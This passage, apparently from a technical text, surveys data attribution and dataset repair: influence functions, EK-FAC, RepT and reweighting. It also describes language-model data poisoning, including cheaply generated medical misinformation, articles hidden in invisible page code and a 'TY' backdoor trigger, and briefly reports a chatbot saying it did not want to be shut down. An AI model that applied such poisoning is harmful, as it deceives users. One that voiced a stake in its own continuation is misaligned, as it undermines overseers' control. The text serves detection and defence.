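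Distance can also miss problems. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, point out that networks learn during training to ignore variation that seems irrelevant, so their representations may hide the differences that cause errors. They instead grouped X-rays by the proportion of coarse to fine patterns in each image. Accuracy varied up to nearly twice as much between these groups as between random groups of the same size and label mix. Results were often worse for images that fitted no large group, but they were better for two conditions in a Spanish dataset. An unusual image is therefore a reason to check the model, but only a test on labelled cases can show whether the model fails.

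### When a group is absent

If Koh and Liang had removed all 24 children, the influence scores would not have revealed the gap. The feature for being a child would have been zero for every training patient, so no patient could have affected its coefficient. With the usual penalty on large coefficients, it would have stayed at zero, and the model would have treated each child as an adult with the same medical history. The most influential patients would all have been adults, probably with unremarkable scores.

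A reviewer who noticed that a child's nearest or most influential training examples were all adults could tell that the prediction had little support. But no explanation could show whether 12.5% or 75% of the missing children had returned to hospital, because the training set, and therefore the model and its explanations, would be the same in both cases. Searching for groups on which the model fails would not help either if the test set also lacked children.

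Finding an absent group requires information from outside the dataset. If 2% of the patients at the hospital that will use the model are children, a representative sample of 20,000 patients would contain about 400 children. The developer can compare that number with the actual count, and do the same for any other attribute recorded in both the dataset and the hospital's records. The developer can also ask doctors which other kinds of patient they expect to see.

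### Outcomes recorded only for selected people

Sometimes the records include people but not their outcomes. A bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a court doesn't learn whether a defendant it detained would have returned for trial. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It makes a new system hard to evaluate because the data come from the decisions the system is supposed to improve, as D'Amour (2025) describes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. In lending, this distorts estimates of a model's fairness as well as its accuracy, according to studies cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

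Lenders don't observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which can leave the default rate among all applicants very uncertain. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines data from a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications. Of the accepted applicants, 169 (4.2%) defaulted. The default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 1.7%, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, to 60.8%, if none would have. Lenders often estimate the missing outcomes with a set of techniques called reject inference, but the paper concludes that these data lack the information needed to determine the correction.

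Collecting more data of the same kind would not solve this problem. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which outcomes are known for a quarter of applicants, half of whom defaulted. One model predicts that everyone will repay and another that everyone will default, so each is wrong for half of the known cases. If all the applicants with unknown outcomes would have repaid, the first model is wrong for 12.5% of the population and the second for 87.5%. If all of them would have defaulted, the figures are reversed. The known records are the same in both situations, so no number of them can show which model is more accurate for the whole population.

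Mansouri's remedy is to state an assumption openly and calculate what follows from it. Let $p$ be the default rate among accepted applicants with certain recorded characteristics, and assume that the odds of default for rejected applicants with the same characteristics differ by at most a factor of $\Gamma$. The hidden default rate then lies between

$$\frac{p}{p+\Gamma(1-p)} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\Gamma p}{1-p+\Gamma p}$$

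A crude calculation for the German bank as a whole gives a default rate among rejected applicants of 2.2% to 8.1% with $\Gamma = 2$, and 0.4% to 30.6% with $\Gamma = 10$. The data cannot determine the right $\Gamma$, but a small value would be hard to defend because the bank deliberately rejected the applicants it considered riskiest.

Example-level explanations can be misleading when a model predicts low risk for a type of applicant the bank used to reject. The nearest and most influential training examples may be accepted applicants with the same income and debts. These examples seem to support the prediction strongly, but a loan officer may have accepted those people because of something the bank never recorded.

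Recovering some of the hidden outcomes narrows the range, and how much it narrows depends on which ones are recovered. Mansouri ranks cases by how uncertain the outcome is, how much it would change the estimate of the model's largest errors, and what it costs to obtain. In an experiment that hid known loan repayments, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity, compared with 16% when they were chosen at random. A hospital could use this approach to trace patients who went elsewhere for later treatment, but a bank could not use it for loans it never made, because there is no repayment to look up.

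## Tracing harmful answers of language models to their training data

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and training raises the probability of the tokens that actually came next in the training text. For a document $d$ with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the loss is

$$\ell(\theta; d) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

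Every token is the label for the text before it, so a reviewer has no label column to check. The reviewer also has to decide which part of an answer to explain. If a chatbot gives a patient a page of sound advice and one wrong dose, the probability of the whole answer depends mostly on the sound advice, so it makes more sense to measure the probability of the wrong dose, given the text before it. In the Qwen3-8B experiments described earlier, this narrower measurement greatly improved the search for planted examples.

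The amount of data also affects how hard it is to trace an answer. Developers first pretrain a model on up to trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, and then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on 5,000 questions and answers can compute an influence score for every one. Scoring all the pretraining data would take about as much computation as pretraining itself, because pretraining consists mainly of computing the gradients that the scores require. The reviewer therefore has to search the pretraining data for a shortlist of texts to score, and this shortlist may leave out the text that influenced the answer.

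Outsiders usually cannot trace a language model's harmful answers to its training data because they don't have the data. Jinesis AI Lab, a research group that uses influence functions to study harmful answers, notes that most models with downloadable parameters, including Llama and DeepSeek, are released without their training data. OLMo and Nemotron 3 are exceptions.

### A small dose of medical misinformation

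Alber and colleagues (2025), at New York University, tested how little false text it takes to corrupt a language model trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. TechSpot reports that they chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They had GPT-3.5 write misinformation about these topics, then replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one field with it. Models trained on the altered collections produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful content on other medical subjects.

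The researchers then tested smaller amounts of misinformation. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes their result for the smallest amount: replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. The 2,000 articles needed for this cost US$5 to generate. The evidence for an effect at this level is modest. A summary by the physician Carew gives a p-value of 0.038 and notes that the study used only one training dataset.

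Standard medical tests did not reveal the problem, because the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on all five benchmarks the researchers tried. Changing the prompts and training the models further to follow instructions did not remove the effect.

Reading a sample of the data would probably not have revealed the false articles. If they were of typical length, about one document in 100,000 was false, so a reviewer who read 1,000 random documents would have had a 1% chance of seeing one. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes having experts screen all the data as impractical and too expensive. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the researchers work, an attacker could also hide false articles in a web page's invisible code, where a program that collects training text might still pick them up.

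To catch the model's harmful answers, the researchers checked its output against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical terms. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that this check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers and that 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The check can protect patients, but it leaves the false articles in the training data. To find those articles, someone would have to work backwards from the harmful answers.

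### Matching the words of an answer

The simplest way to trace an answer to the training data is to look for parts of it that appear there word for word. A program builds an index of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. It can then find any phrase by repeatedly halving the range of the index it searches, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens. For each starting point in the answer, it looks up the longest phrase beginning there that occurs in the data. It discards phrases made only of common words and shows the documents that contain the rest. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's OLMo models.

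A match between a phrase in a harmful answer and a training document proves that the phrase was in the training data, but not that the model learned the claim from that document. A web page that debunks a vaccine myth may quote the myth in full. A model can also learn a claim from many differently worded articles and state it in words that appear in none of them.

Ordinary text search can find documents that don't match the query exactly. The standard method, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It takes little enough compute to run on very large collections, so it can also produce a shortlist for slower methods. But it doesn't use the model, so its ranking doesn't depend on what the model learned from the documents.

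### Approximate curvature

Influence functions do use the model itself. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used EK-FAC, the curvature approximation mentioned earlier, to apply them to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately. Suppose a layer has 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, and so 16 million weights. Its full curvature matrix would have 256 trillion entries. But the gradient for a single token has a simple form, $\delta a^\top$, where $a$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. EK-FAC uses this to replace the full matrix with two much smaller ones:

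1. It averages $aa^\top$ and $\delta\delta^\top$ over many tokens. This gives two matrices, $A$ and $S$, with 16 million entries each.
2. It finds the eigenvectors of both, $Q_A$ and $Q_S$. These are its estimate of the directions in which the loss curves.
3. It rotates sample gradients into these directions and records the average square of each entry, $\Lambda_{ij}$, as the strength of the curvature there.
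4. It rotates the gradient $V$ of the answer under review in the same way, divides each entry by $\Lambda_{ij}$ plus the damping constant $\lambda$, and rotates the result back:

$$H^{-1}V \approx Q_S\left[\frac{Q_S^\top V Q_A}{\Lambda + \lambda}\right]Q_A^\top$$

The last step divides each entry separately. The influence of a training text is the product of this result and the text's own gradient, summed over layers.

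Computing the gradients of the training texts still takes a lot of computation. Grosse and colleagues reduced it by computing each text's gradient once and reusing it for dozens of answers, and by trying a filter that kept only texts sharing distinctive words with the prompt and answer. They could still search only a fraction of the pretraining data, and they expect that they missed texts more influential than the ones they found.

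In one case, a chatbot said that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training texts shared little with this answer except short phrases. One was a news story about a government with no right to "continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert. If larger models generalise in this way, a text can contribute to a harmful answer without sharing many words with it.

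A training text's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order from those in the prompt and answer. A text that names a disease and then a drug might therefore have little measured influence on an answer that goes from the drug to the disease. Influence was also spread over many texts, so deleting the most influential few might not change the answer.

Grosse and colleagues computed influence scores for the pretrained model, but the chatbot's reply came from a fine-tuned one, so their lists could not include a fine-tuning example even if one caused the reply. They also checked their scores against a mathematical approximation of what training would do, without retraining the large models.

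### Compressed gradients

A reviewer who expects to investigate many answers can compute the training gradients once and store them. At four bytes per number, however, one gradient of a model with seven billion parameters takes up 28 gigabytes. The usual solution is a random projection, as in TRAK, which multiplies each gradient $g$ by a random matrix $P$ with only thousands of rows. With suitable scaling, products between gradients stay about the same on average:

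$$(Pg)\cdot(Ph) \approx g \cdot h$$

The reviewer stores $Pg$ for every training text. Each new answer then requires one gradient, one compression and a short dot product with each stored $Pg$. A method called LoGra saves more work by compressing $a$ and $\delta$ before multiplying them. If it reduces each to 64 numbers, the 4,000-by-4,000 layer contributes 4,096 numbers instead of 16 million, and the reviewer never has to compute the full gradient.

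Some methods also ignore the length of the gradients and compare only their directions, using cosine similarity. LESS, which was designed for choosing fine-tuning data, is one example. On the *DATE-LM* benchmark tasks, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that methods using cosine similarity were consistently better at detecting toxic training examples than those using plain dot products.

Storing compressed gradients makes a search faster, but if scores from the uncompressed gradients do not measure what caused an answer, scores from the compressed ones will not either.

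### Evidence against influence functions

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly do not work on these models. In their first experiment, they fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models on 20 harmful examples, such as instructions for identity theft, mixed with harmless ones. The models then complied with about 90% of other harmful requests. For each harmful answer, the researchers checked whether the training example ranked most influential was one of the 20.

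| Method | Llama 2, 20 of 40 harmful | Llama 2, 20 of 250 harmful | Mistral, 20 of 40 harmful | Mistral, 20 of 250 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product | 95.0% | 0.1% | 82.5% | 21.2% |
| Influence function (LiSSA) | 95.0% | 0.3% | 82.5% | 21.2% |
| Influence function (DataInf) | 92.5% | 7.3% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| Representation similarity | 97.5% | 97.7% | 100% | 96.0% |

Influence functions failed to find the harmful training examples when these were rare, which is the realistic case. Comparing the model's internal representations worked much better, though the table somewhat overstates how well. When 20 of 250 examples were harmful, the 20 examples this method ranked highest included only about 10 of the harmful ones for Llama 2 and about 3 for Mistral.

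One reason the researchers give for the failure is that the damping constant can outweigh the curvature, so that the inverse Hessian does little more than multiply every gradient by the same number. This would explain why LiSSA did no better than a plain gradient product. Another is that fine-tuning may not reach a minimum of the loss, although the derivation assumes that it does.

Their third reason, that changes in parameters do not reflect changes in behaviour, is less convincing. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning each moved the parameters of Llama 2 by a distance of 0.13, yet only the harmful kind destroyed the model's safety training. But the two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, about the distance expected if they had moved at right angles to each other. Influence functions use the direction of a change as well as its size, so the equal distances are not evidence against these methods.

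The test also favours representation similarity, because a method counts as correct if it finds examples of the same kind as the answer, which representation similarity is designed to do. However, the researchers also trained new models on the examples each method selected. Those selected by representation similarity gave better results on two of three tasks, and all methods did about equally well on the third. The researchers did not test EK-FAC.

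### Tracing through internal representations

In a follow-up, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the same team added information about the training error to representation similarity. Their method, RepT, works as follows:

1. It compares the representations in neighbouring layers on a small sample and picks the layer where they differ most, or the last layer if no layer stands out.
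2. For each training example, it takes that layer's representation of the last token of the prompt, which summarises the request.
3. It adds the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the first token of the response. This shows how the representation would have to change to produce the response.
4. It does the same for the harmful answer and ranks the training examples by cosine similarity.

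The team tested RepT on three kinds of planted defect. In the first test, 250 of 5,000 examples were harmful. The second used a backdoor: 250 of 5,000 instructions began with the trigger "TY", and their responses had a changed tone. In the third, 100 of 1,000 examples were false statements, such as that the chemical symbol for silver is Na. The table gives the share of planted examples among the ten ranked highest for Qwen2.5-7B.

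| Method | Harmful examples | Backdoor | False symbol for silver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Influence function | 4% | 2% | 98% |
| TracIn | 34% | 6% | 94% |
| LoGra | 36% | 8% | 88% |
| LESS | 98% | 24% | 55% |
| RepT | 99% | 100% | 99% |

The influence function did well on the false symbol, so such methods do not always fail on language models. The researchers attribute part of the poor results elsewhere to response length. Short responses tend to have larger gradients, which moves short examples up the ranking regardless of their content.

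RepT's nearly perfect scores come from planted examples that resembled the test question and, within each group, each other, which made them easier to recognise. *DATE-LM* includes a harder version of the first task. Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into about 10,000 harmless ones, then added safe examples that looked like the unsafe ones, such as polite refusals of toxic requests. With these additions, the average precision of plain representation similarity for an eight-billion-parameter model fell from 0.989 to 0.585, and that of LESS from 0.627 to 0.372. The average precision of WildGuard, a classifier that judges the text itself, barely changed, from 0.827 to 0.817. Jiao and colleagues did not test RepT, but it also relies on similar representations, so it could have the same problem.

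A developer looking for openly harmful examples in a fine-tuning set may do better with a classifier than with attribution. Attribution is more useful for errors that a general classifier is not designed to detect, such as a wrong chemical symbol.

### Attribution compared with text search

Earlier benchmarks gave conflicting results on whether attribution finds the source of a fact better than BM25. The main reason seems to be how many words the question shares with its source. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao and colleagues reduced this overlap by replacing names in the supporting texts with related ones, such as Google for Microsoft. For the eight-billion-parameter model, BM25 then placed 31% of the supporting texts in its top 50, while gradient similarity and representation similarity each placed 63%. The plain gradient product, also an attribution method, placed only 23%.

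In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attribution methods by changing one property of the data at a time. They fine-tuned a model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so that the model could have learned each fact only from the documents stating it. BM25 did well throughout because each fact had distinctive names. The gradient methods did worse as the data became more realistic. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of correct documents found fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. Irrelevant documents worded like the question reduced TRAK's share to nearly zero.

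Part of the problem was the loss. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token, the gradients of the usual loss and of an alternative based on the odds are related by

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

When the model has learned a fact well and gives the token that states it a probability $p$ of 0.99, the usual loss shrinks that token's gradient a hundredfold. The token then counts for less than the filler around it, and averaging over the whole document dilutes its contribution further. Yu and colleagues therefore switched to the alternative loss and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document. The table shows the share of correct documents that a plain gradient product found in one of the hardest settings.

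| Loss | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Odds-based | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The improvement partly carried over to an existing benchmark of real facts, where the researchers removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. When EK-FAC was used to rank the documents, accuracy on the facts fell by 30% with the usual method and by 46% with both changes. This is better evidence that influence functions can find causes in language models than a resemblance test could provide, but it is limited to single-token answers from fine-tuned models.

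Text search often fails to find the source of a model's answer when the question is indirect. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. They included decoys that kept an article's topic and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts needed for the answer. The best of eleven text-matching methods placed a true source in its top ten for 55.7% of plain questions and 12.0% of indirect ones. A ranking model trained on answers with known sources raised these figures to 77.2% and 17.7%.

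They caution that a high rank is evidence that a document supports an answer but doesn't prove that the document caused it. They also advise against using such rankings to assign legal responsibility automatically.

### When every top-ranked example looks harmless

Reading the top-ranked examples one at a time works if one of them contains the error, but it can fail when the defect is a pattern across many examples. In the "TY" backdoor in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, each poisoned example was an ordinary instruction with two extra letters at the front and a response in an unusual tone. A reviewer who saw only one could easily take the letters for a typing error. But 250 examples with the same letters and the same change of tone taught the models to change their tone in over 99% of new cases with those letters.

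An inaccurate ranking makes the pattern even harder to see. At the influence function's rate of 2%, most lists of ten would contain no poisoned examples, and very few would contain the two or more needed to notice a repetition. With RepT, all ten examples would begin with "TY", compared with only 5% of the training set. The reviewer should therefore compare the list with the rest of the data, for example by counting how often each word, format and source appears in the top 100 and in the whole set.

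Counting works for "TY" because the trigger is always the same two letters. The false vaccine articles in Alber and colleagues' study had no such marker, and a list of them might look like ordinary medical writing. Only someone who knows that the claims are false would recognise what the articles have in common.

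## Confirming the cause and repairing the data

A list of influential examples or a bright patch on a heat map suggests a possible cause. To confirm it, the developer has to change the suspected cause and check that the model's behaviour changes too. Retraining on altered data shows whether those data caused the failure. Altering the input shows whether the trained model relies on a cue, and testing on data from elsewhere shows whether the problem matters outside the place where the training data came from.

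### Removing the suspects and retraining

Suppose a model is right for only 71% of test patients with scarred lungs, and an influence ranking flags 300 training scans. The developer trains the model five times on each of three datasets: all the data, the data without the flagged scans, and the data without 300 scans chosen at random. The five runs use different random seeds, which set the initial parameters and the order of the examples. The table gives invented results for the patients with scarred lungs.

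| Training data | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scans | 68% | 74% | 71% | 69% | 73% | 71% |
| Without 300 random scans | 73% | 70% | 67% | 74% | 71% | 71% |
| Without the 300 suspects | 79% | 75% | 81% | 77% | 78% | 78% |

Removing 300 scans at random is the control, because deleting any 300 scans changes the model a little. Random removal left the average at 71%, so the developer's removal gained 7 points over the control. That gain depends on which scans the developer removed rather than how many.

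A developer who used only one seed could have measured a gain over random removal of 3 points (seed 4) or 14 points (seed 3). With all five seeds, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 11. This interval accounts for variation between training runs but not for the choice of test patients. If the test set has 200 patients with scarred lungs, a 7-point gain corresponds to 14 of them.

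The random scans used as a control should resemble the suspects. If all 300 suspects are labelled "healthy", removing them also makes pneumonia more common in the training data, which could by itself raise accuracy on sick patients. In that case, the developer should draw the random scans from the same class, and preferably from the same hospital. The developer should also test on different patients from those used to compute the influence scores, because a ranking built to explain certain errors may help only with those errors.

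Relabelling the suspect scans instead of removing them helps to distinguish between possible causes. If accuracy rises to 81% after experts correct the labels, the wrong labels were lowering accuracy and the images themselves were useful. If the experts find that the labels were right, a cue that the scans share may have lowered accuracy.

### Editing the cue and testing elsewhere

The pasting and cutting tests for shortcuts can be repeated on the retrained models. Suppose pasting a hospital's tag onto healthy scans changes 90% of the predictions to "sick" in the original models and in those retrained after random removal, but only 20% in those retrained after targeted removal. Then the removed scans were a main source of the shortcut. If the figure stays at 90% after targeted removal, the model still relies on the tag because it can learn the shortcut from the remaining scans.

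A successful repair can lower accuracy at the original hospital, because the shortcut worked there. Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two sources. When the diagnosis could almost be predicted from the source alone, the networks did better on data from those two sources but worse on X-rays from Indiana. A developer who tested only on data from the original sources would have rejected a repair that removed this shortcut.

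### Why influence scores need this check

Influence scores can depend heavily on arbitrary details of training. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021) trained small networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using 1,000 images. They changed one training setting at a time and measured the rank correlation between the old and new scores.

| Method | New initial parameters | New data order | New batch size |
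|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Influence functions | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| TracIn (checkpoints) | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Representer points | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Influence functions gave almost unrelated rankings for networks that differed only in their initial weights. The top tenth of the rankings was somewhat more stable, overlapping by 26% when chance alone would give 10%. Leave-one-out retraining was just as unstable, probably because the networks were at least 95% accurate and removing one image changed them so little that the measured differences were mostly noise.

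Stable scores are not necessarily useful. Representer points were among the most stable methods in the study but among the worst at finding deliberately poisoned examples. Averaging scores over several trained networks made every method more stable. Averaged TracIn scores were best at finding the poisoned examples on both datasets tested, while averaged influence functions worked on one dataset and failed on the other.

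Influence functions can also be inaccurate when the starting point stays the same. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, used networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly and trained them on Iris, a set of flower measurements. They removed examples and continued training from the finished parameters, so different random starts cannot explain their results. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the estimates were also less accurate in deeper networks. Basu and colleagues attribute this partly to the loss curving more sharply in deep networks, which makes a straight-line approximation less accurate. On ImageNet, they found that even the results of actual retraining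 were noisy.

Others questioned this explanation. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, re-examined the experiments because they considered the reason for the fragility unclear. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, had already split the gap between influence scores and retraining into five parts:

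1. Retraining usually starts from new random parameters, while the formula describes a small move away from the trained ones.
2. Damping has the same effect as a penalty on moving far from the trained parameters.
3. Most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so part of the change after retraining comes from the extra training.
4. The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
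5. Software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

The first three parts accounted for most of the gap. In most networks, the last two were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues therefore argue that influence functions give a fairly accurate estimate of something other than retraining. For an example $z_i$, they estimate the parameters that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} D\big(f_\theta(x_j), f_{\hat\theta}(x_j)\big) - \frac{1}{n}\,\ell(\theta; z_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \hat\theta\rVert^2$$

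where $f_\theta(x_j)$ is the new model's prediction for example $j$ and $D$ measures its distance from the old model's prediction. The middle term rewards a higher loss on $z_i$, and the other two keep the predictions and parameters close to what they were. The result is a model that has partly unlearned one example and otherwise changed as little as possible.

This quantity can still help find wrong labels, but it doesn't predict what will happen if a hospital deletes the records and trains a new model. Bae and colleagues also point out that comparing a half-trained network with a retrained one mostly measures the extra training. The random-removal control accounts for this because its models train for as long as the others.

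Repairs usually involve groups of examples, and Hammoudeh and Lowd note that a group's total effect is often much larger than the sum of its members' separate effects. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) shows that predicted and actual group effects correlated well on real datasets, even when the predictions were far off in size, but that this correlation is not guaranteed. Influence scores may therefore help a developer decide which group to remove first, but they are a poor guide to how much accuracy will improve.

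Later estimators reduce parts of the problem. EK-FAC approximates the curvature better than older methods, but in Bae and colleagues' analysis this closes only one of the smaller parts of the gap. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) develops a group score that accounts for interactions between examples, which a plain sum ignores. In the GPT-2 test described earlier, even EK-FAC scores averaged over ten models predicted the results of retraining only moderately well, so it is still necessary to check by retraining.

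### Choosing a repair

The table lists the main repairs. None of them fixes a proxy label, which requires a better label for every record.

| Repair | When it fits | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel | Labels are wrong | Experts who can find the true label |
| Drop | Examples are harmful and beyond correction | A retraining test |
| Reweight | Examples are correct but a group is rare | Group labels |
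| Collect new cases | A group is missing or has too few members | Access to those cases |
| Retrain the last layer | The model has learned the real sign but prefers a shortcut | A balanced sample with group labels |
| Suppress the cue inside the model | The model represents the cue separately | Examples with and without the cue |
| Add counterfactual examples | The data contain few or no exceptions to a shortcut | An image generator and someone to judge its images |

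Relabelling an example keeps information that deleting it would lose. In experiments summarised by appliedAI, a German organisation, Kong and colleagues (2022) added increasing amounts of label noise to four datasets. Relabelling the examples with harmful influence scores gave better models than deleting them or changing random labels. Because the method relabels automatically, it could give wrong labels to rare but correctly labelled cases in real data.

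Reweighting makes each member of a rare group count for more in the training loss. In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested it on ISIC 2020, a set of 32,692 skin images, some of which include a ruler. They grouped the images by diagnosis and estimated presence of a ruler, then weighted each image in inverse proportion to its group's size. A malignant lesion with a ruler then counted about 136 times as much as a benign one without a ruler. Worst-group accuracy rose from 0% to 58.6%, but average accuracy fell from 98.2% to 74.8%.

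This loss in average accuracy is partly misleading, because 98.2% of the test images showed benign lesions, and a model that called every lesion benign would have matched the original model's average accuracy. But the reweighted model was wrong on about 1,600 of the 6,345 test images. Only 115 images showed malignant lesions, so nearly all of these errors were false alarms. A clinic would have to decide whether the cancers the model caught were worth the unnecessary examinations.

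On chest X-rays, where medical devices were correlated with collapsed lungs in the training data, reweighting raised both worst-group accuracy, from 35.6% to 71.0%, and average accuracy, from 63.9% to 80.0%. In the test set, each class had about as many images with devices as without.

Giving a group's examples more weight does not add information about the group. If a dataset has four children and each counts a thousand times, the model still has only four children to learn from, and an error in one child's record also counts a thousand times. Collecting new cases is a better repair for a group this small. The new cases need to differ from one another, since 100 scans from one ward may share the same scanner and labelling habits.

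### Correcting the model instead of the data

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) trains on the existing data but minimises the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. In practice, the method gives more weight to groups whose loss has been high. It needs strong weight decay or early stopping, because a large network can memorise even the rarest group, and the training losses are then too small to guide the weighting.

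Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a small set with the same number of examples from each group. This can work when the earlier layers detect both the illness and the tag, but the last layer gives the tag too much weight.

P-ClArC (projective class artifact compensation) removes the cue from the network's internal representation $a$. The developer takes examples of one class with and without the cue and finds the direction $v$, of length one, in which their representations differ. If $\bar a$ is the average representation without the cue, a new step inside the network replaces $a$ with

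$$a - v\,v^\top(a - \bar a)$$

Every case then has the same value along $v$, so the later layers can't use it. If signs of the illness lie partly along the same direction, the network loses some of those too. A variant, RR-ClArC, leaves the representation alone and trains the network further with a penalty for sensitivity to $v$.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, make a still smaller change. They take an image with the cue and a cleaned copy, use an attribution method to pick one layer, and edit its weights so that both images produce similar signals in that layer. They report that a single cleaned example can be enough. But like the other repairs in this group, this one leaves the defect in the dataset, so the next model trained on it can learn the same shortcut.

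### Adding counterfactual examples

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates the exceptions that the data lack. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*:

1. A generator makes small changes to a training image until the model's prediction switches.
2. A teacher, who can be a person who knows the subject, judges whether the true class has changed too.
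3. If it has not, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The developer retrains the model and can repeat the process.

For example, the generator might add a tag to a healthy patient's X-ray, and the model might then predict "sick". A radiologist sees that the lungs are still healthy, so the edited X-ray is added to the training set as a healthy example with a tag. The method doesn't need group labels and can work even if every tagged patient in the original data is sick.

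The teacher's judgement is essential. In a test on simple computer-drawn squares, a teacher who accepted or rejected images at random reduced the model's accuracy to chance. A human teacher improved the model, though not as much as a second model trained on unbiased data did.

The results also depend on the generator. On tissue images from two hospitals, where image colour correlated with the diagnosis, accuracy started at 55.3%. The authors' own generator raised it to 78.7%, while three others left it unchanged or lowered it. On pictures of faces with a copyright tag, one of those three did as well as the authors' generator.

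### A comparison with scarce data

Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender compared five of these repairs in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), under conditions much like those of a small medical project. They used five image tasks:

- In Squares, the model judges the brightness of a square, and the brightness of the background is the irrelevant cue.
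- In Smiling, it judges whether a person is smiling, and the cue is how opaque a watermark is.
- In Blond, it judges hair colour, and the cue is gender.
- In Camelyon17, it looks for breast cancer in tissue, and the cue is the colour typical of each hospital.
- In Follicles, it judges the maturity of follicles in the ovary, and the cue is their size.

For each of the first four tasks, they drew 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation (choosing between versions of a repaired model). In the two-sided version, the cue appeared in 2% of one class and 98% of the other. In the one-sided version, it appeared in half of one class and 2% of the other. Each minority group had eight training images and two validation images. Follicles kept its natural mix of 1,507 images, in which the cue and the class were more weakly correlated.

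The table shows accuracy on separate test images, averaged over the four groups. In these results, the methods that need group labels had the true ones. The last row instead shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over the nine datasets.

| Dataset | No repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |
| Squares, two-sided | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
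| Squares, one-sided | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, two-sided | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Smiling, one-sided | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Blond, two-sided | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Blond, one-sided | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
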